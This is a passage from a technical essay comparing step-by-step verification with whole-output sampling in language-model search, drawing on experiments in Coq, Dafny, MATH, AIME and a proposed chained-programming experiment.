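2. Let the model extend it until the verifier can give a verdict. In Coq this takes one command, and in Dafny it can take a whole function.
3. Discard the extension if it fails. If it passes, add it to the tree as a new branch.
4. Repeat until a complete program passes or the budget runs out.

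The search can get out of dead ends by returning to an earlier branch and trying a different continuation. Every method had a budget of 5,000 tokens from the model, including tokens in failed attempts. The budget didn't count the verifier's work, which takes little computation by comparison.

The tree search solved about 30 percentage points more of the problems than repeated sampling of whole programs. In Dafny this was a fourfold increase, and in Coq whole-program sampling solved nothing. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also ran a tree search that judged partial programs by having the model complete them, without using the verifier along the way, and it came second. Keeping promising partial programs therefore seems to have helped on its own, and the verifier helped further. A method that showed the model the verifier's error messages did worse than whole-program sampling.

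Passing the check is necessary, because no later line can repair a partial program that has failed. The search also discards an extension if the verifier gives no verdict within a set number of draws, but it can try the same place again, so this error is temporary. Passing isn't near-sufficient, because a definition can pass the verifier and still make the later proof very hard. One of the nine Dafny problems and three of the six Coq problems were not solved by any method. The researchers note that longer Coq proofs require planning, which a verdict on each command doesn't provide.

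The Coq result is the closest of these to the predicted gap, but it doesn't measure how wide the gap is. If a program takes 250 tokens, the budget covers only twenty attempts, and twenty failures are about as likely at a success rate of one in ten thousand as at one in $10^{20}$.

### Redrawing the steps of a mathematical solution

Most mathematical solutions in ordinary language have no verifier, so researchers use learned checks. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) tested a method very close to stepwise rejection sampling. The model writes one paragraph of a solution, and a learned checker scores it between 0 and 1. One version accepts the paragraph if the score reaches a threshold, and another accepts it with a probability equal to the score. After 32 rejections in a row, the method can go back one step, start again, keep the best rejected candidate or give up.

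The generators were Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the main checker was a Qwen model with 7 billion. On 500 competition problems from the MATH collection, the method with the 1-billion-parameter generator matched the best accuracy of beam search while generating about a fiftieth as many tokens. The method also did better than choosing among up to 128 finished solutions, either by majority vote or by a vote weighted with the checker's scores. With 32 solutions per problem and a weighted vote, the 1-billion-parameter model matched a single attempt by a 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

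These budgets include rejected tokens but not the checker's computation. If computation per token is proportional to a model's size, a checker with 7 billion parameters takes seven times as much computation to read a step as the smaller generator takes to write it. The weighted vote needs a similar amount of extra computation, since the checker also reads its finished solutions. But a plain majority vote uses no checker, so comparing it with the stepwise method by token count leaves out about seven-eighths of the stepwise method's computation. Whether the stepwise method still wins once this is included depends on how much computation a check can use before the method loses its advantage.

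Going back one step gave higher accuracy than starting again, and it took fewer tokens. This agrees with Simon's watchmaker example.

On MATH, a threshold of 0.99 worked best with one solution per problem, but more lenient thresholds worked better with many. Uscidda and colleagues attribute this to the strict check making the solutions more alike. On 90 harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the strict threshold was best at every budget. They suggest that small errors are more likely to make the answer wrong on these problems.

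Even with the strict threshold, the method drew and checked only about 20 steps per MATH problem, so the checker accepted most solutions after a few redraws. These results therefore provide little evidence about searches where good outputs are extremely rare.

### When guided search falls behind

Yu and colleagues, who traced most failed searches to discarded live prefixes, found that beam search lost its early lead over independent sampling at every difficulty level of the MATH problems. They used two kinds of scorer, both the same size as the generator. One estimated the chance that a prefix would lead to the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct. The table shows beam search's lead over independent sampling, in percentage points of problems solved, using DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model. Negative numbers mean that independent sampling solved more.

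| Difficulty level | Chance scorer, 1 solution | Chance scorer, 32 solutions | Step scorer, 1 solution | Step scorer, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Here, guided search's disadvantage at 32 solutions mostly grew with difficulty. With flawless checks, harder problems should favour guided search, because there is more searching to save. The disadvantage grew further on unfamiliar problems. When the researchers left the hardest level out of the training data, the chance scorer's deficit on that level rose from 23.9 points to 32.8.

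The comparison is even less favourable to guided search if we count step draws. The researchers compared the methods at equal numbers of finished solutions, but the beam search drew eight candidates at every step for each solution it kept. One guided solution therefore took about as many step draws as eight independent ones. On MATH, independent sampling solved as many problems as search guided by the chance scorer once each method produced four solutions. Both methods solve more problems as the number of solutions grows, so eight independent solutions must have solved more than one guided solution did, and guided search loses its early lead at equal numbers of draws.

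However, the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of the solutions was right. Someone with eight solutions and no exact way to check the finished solutions still has to choose one, and may find a single guided solution more useful.

Drawing more candidates per step didn't help either, and it sometimes reduced the number of problems solved. This is probably because beam search keeps a fixed number of prefixes. If it keeps eight out of 64 candidates, it loses every good prefix when eight bad ones, or one candidate in eight, outrank them. With 256 candidates, those eight are only one in 32. A false acceptance in beam search can therefore cause a false rejection by taking a good prefix's place. Stepwise rejection sampling avoids this because it compares each candidate with a threshold instead of with the other candidates.

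Yu and colleagues also tried completing each candidate once and having the chance scorer judge the finished solution instead of the prefix. This raised the share of selections that kept a live prefix by 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points. The result supports the case for whole-output checks, although the completions require extra draws.

These results are compatible with the good results of LATTS. Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any sampled solution was right, which in effect gave whole-output sampling a flawless final check. In the LATTS experiments, every method had to choose one answer by a vote or a learned score, so whole-output sampling could easily lose a right answer that came up only once. The LATTS checker was also seven times as large as the smaller generator, and it may have recognised good steps that the generator seldom wrote. Checking steps helps most when the final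 check is poor and the step checker is more capable than the generator.

### Better checks at the end

A searcher can also use the extra computation for the final check. Zhao and colleagues did this by having Gemini 1.5 Pro judge its own solutions. The table compares a single attempt, the most common answer among 200 attempts, and the attempt with the best verdicts. LiveBench is a collection of mathematics and reasoning questions.

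| Problems | Single attempt | Most common of 200 | Best verdicts of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench mathematics (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

Each figure comes from a single run. On AIME, taking the most common answer from 10,000 attempts was no more accurate than taking it from 50. Judging each solution separately was more accurate but took a lot of computation. In the scaling study, the model judged each of 200 solutions 50 times, for a total of 10,000 judgments per problem.

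Tests have found two ways to make a language model's judgments of solutions more accurate. One is to show the model other solutions to the same problem, because errors are likely where the solutions disagree. The other is to have the model rewrite a solution as a formal sequence of theorems and proofs before judging it. Both make it easier to find the step where a solution went wrong.

The experiment didn't include a step check, so it can't show whether checking steps works better than checking finished outputs. It shows that sampling whole outputs can work when only one solution in 200 is right, as on the competition problem described earlier. At a success rate of one in $10^{20}$, even a perfect final check wouldn't help, because any practical number of samples would be unlikely to include a correct solution.

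DeepSeek's developers tried step rewards and tree search before choosing to score only final results. In their report on R1, they write that a learned step scorer can help rank finished answers or guide a search, but that in their experiments the advantage was limited compared with the extra computation. They modelled their tree search on AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. Because text allows vastly more continuations than Go, they limited the number of branches at each point, and the search could then get stuck among mediocre answers. They also found it difficult to train a good scorer for partial answers, so the model didn't keep improving through its own searches. They still thought tree search could help a finished model that already has a good scorer. They gave no error rates for their scorers, so we can't tell which condition failed.

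### How finely to check

Researchers have recently studied how often a searcher should check. Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, compared scoring finished solutions with a beam search that scores every step, using the same number of generated tokens for both. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the generator. A single attempt succeeds more than 70% of the time on easy MATH problems and less than 30% of the time on hard ones.

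| Problems and budget | Scoring finished solutions | Scoring every step |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, 4 candidates | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| Easy, 32 candidates | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| Hard, 4 candidates | 41.2% | 43.8% |
| Hard, 32 candidates | 55.4% | 63.1% |

The pattern fits the theory, since step checks save more work when success is rare, but the evidence is weak. Krasniqi and colleagues write that scoring every step does better on both kinds of problem at the larger budget, but their own figures for easy problems contradict this. They also define difficulty as the chance that an attempt succeeds, then treat problems with a higher chance as harder. On AIME, the two methods differ by only two problems out of 30.

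What a check tests can matter more than how often it runs. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an exact check for calculations in science problems that recomputes each step and compares the numbers and units. It rejects every arithmetic error in the operations it covers, but it accepts a correct calculation that uses the initial velocity where the problem calls for the final one. Running such a check after every step doesn't reduce this kind of false acceptance.

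To catch wrong steps that pass the exact check, they added a learned check trained on examples of such steps. They made these examples by swapping a formula or a variable in a correct step and recomputing the result. During a search, the exact check runs first, so if it rejects 40% of candidates, the learned check runs only on the remaining 60%.

Zi and colleagues also list how often existing learned checks find the first error in a flawed solution. The step check from Math-Shepherd, which Krasniqi and colleagues used, finds it in 32% of flawed solutions to school problems and 15% of those to OlympiadBench problems. Not every miss is a false acceptance, because a check can also miss the first error by rejecting an earlier, correct step. Still, a check that finds so few errors can't be near-sufficient for a long output.

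This weakness is hard to see in short outputs. The correct OlympiadBench solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected average about nine steps. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the limit $\alpha < p/(n(1-p))$ is 1, so even a check that accepts every step is strict enough. Sampling whole outputs then succeeds 39% of the time.

### An experiment that could show the gap

Some problems in these collections probably have tiny success rates, but an average over the whole collection hides them. A researcher who draws 200 solutions per problem will usually find no correct ones whether the success rate is one in a million or one in $10^{20}$. Longer problems also tend to have harder steps, so comparing them with shorter ones doesn't isolate the effect of length.

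A better experiment would vary only the number of steps. Researchers could collect small programming exercises that a model solves about 30% of the time and chain them together, so that each program's output becomes the next one's input and the chain works only if every program is correct. They would use hidden tests to determine which programs are correct, but the step check would run without access to those tests. The correct answer shouldn't be the model's most common one, because voting could then find it, as it did in MAKER's million-move puzzle.

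With $p = 0.3$, the formulas for step draws predict these averages. The leaky-check column assumes that mistakes stay hidden until an exact final check. The last column assumes that the check permanently rejects 5% of good steps and that each exercise has only one acceptable solution.

| Steps | Whole outputs | Flawless step check | Leaky check ($\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0$) | Chance that any search can succeed if $\beta = 0.05$ |
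|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111 | 10 | 12 | 86% |
| 6 | 8,200 | 20 | 35 | 74% |
| 12 | 23 million | 40 | 135 | 54% |
| 24 | $8 \times 10^{13}$ | 80 | 1,000 | 29% |
| 48 | $6 \times 10^{26}$ | 160 | 29,000 | 9% |

Whole-output sampling is practical only for the first two lengths. If the compute it needs there matches the amount predicted from the product of the measured step success rates, the researchers can calculate the compute needed for the other lengths. They would have to measure $p$ at every position, since a model's accuracy can change as its output gets longer.

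They would also measure the check's errors directly, on steps the generator wrote. Running the check many times on each step would separate transient errors from persistent ones. To test calibration, they could complete some prefixes many times and see whether prefixes scored 0.6 succeed twice as often as those scored 0.3. This works only close to the end of a chain, where successes are common enough to count. Some exercises should have several right answers that differ in how hard they make the next exercise, because otherwise all live prefixes of the same length have nearly the same value.

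Researchers should use the same final check for every method and report step draws separately from the computation spent on checking. A random check and an exact one, like the controls Botta and colleagues used, would show how much of the gain comes from the step check's judgments and how much its errors reduce that gain.

The growth in cost would then provide an independent estimate of the false acceptance rate. For long outputs, each further step multiplies the number of draws by about $1/s$, where $s$ is the share of accepted steps that are good. Rearranging the formula for $s$ gives

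$$\alpha = \frac{p\,(1-\beta)\,(1-s)}{s\,(1-p)}.$$

If this estimate matches the rate measured step by step, false acceptances explain the extra draws. If the estimate is much higher, something else is lengthening the search. For example, the generator may seldom find a good next step from some live prefixes.
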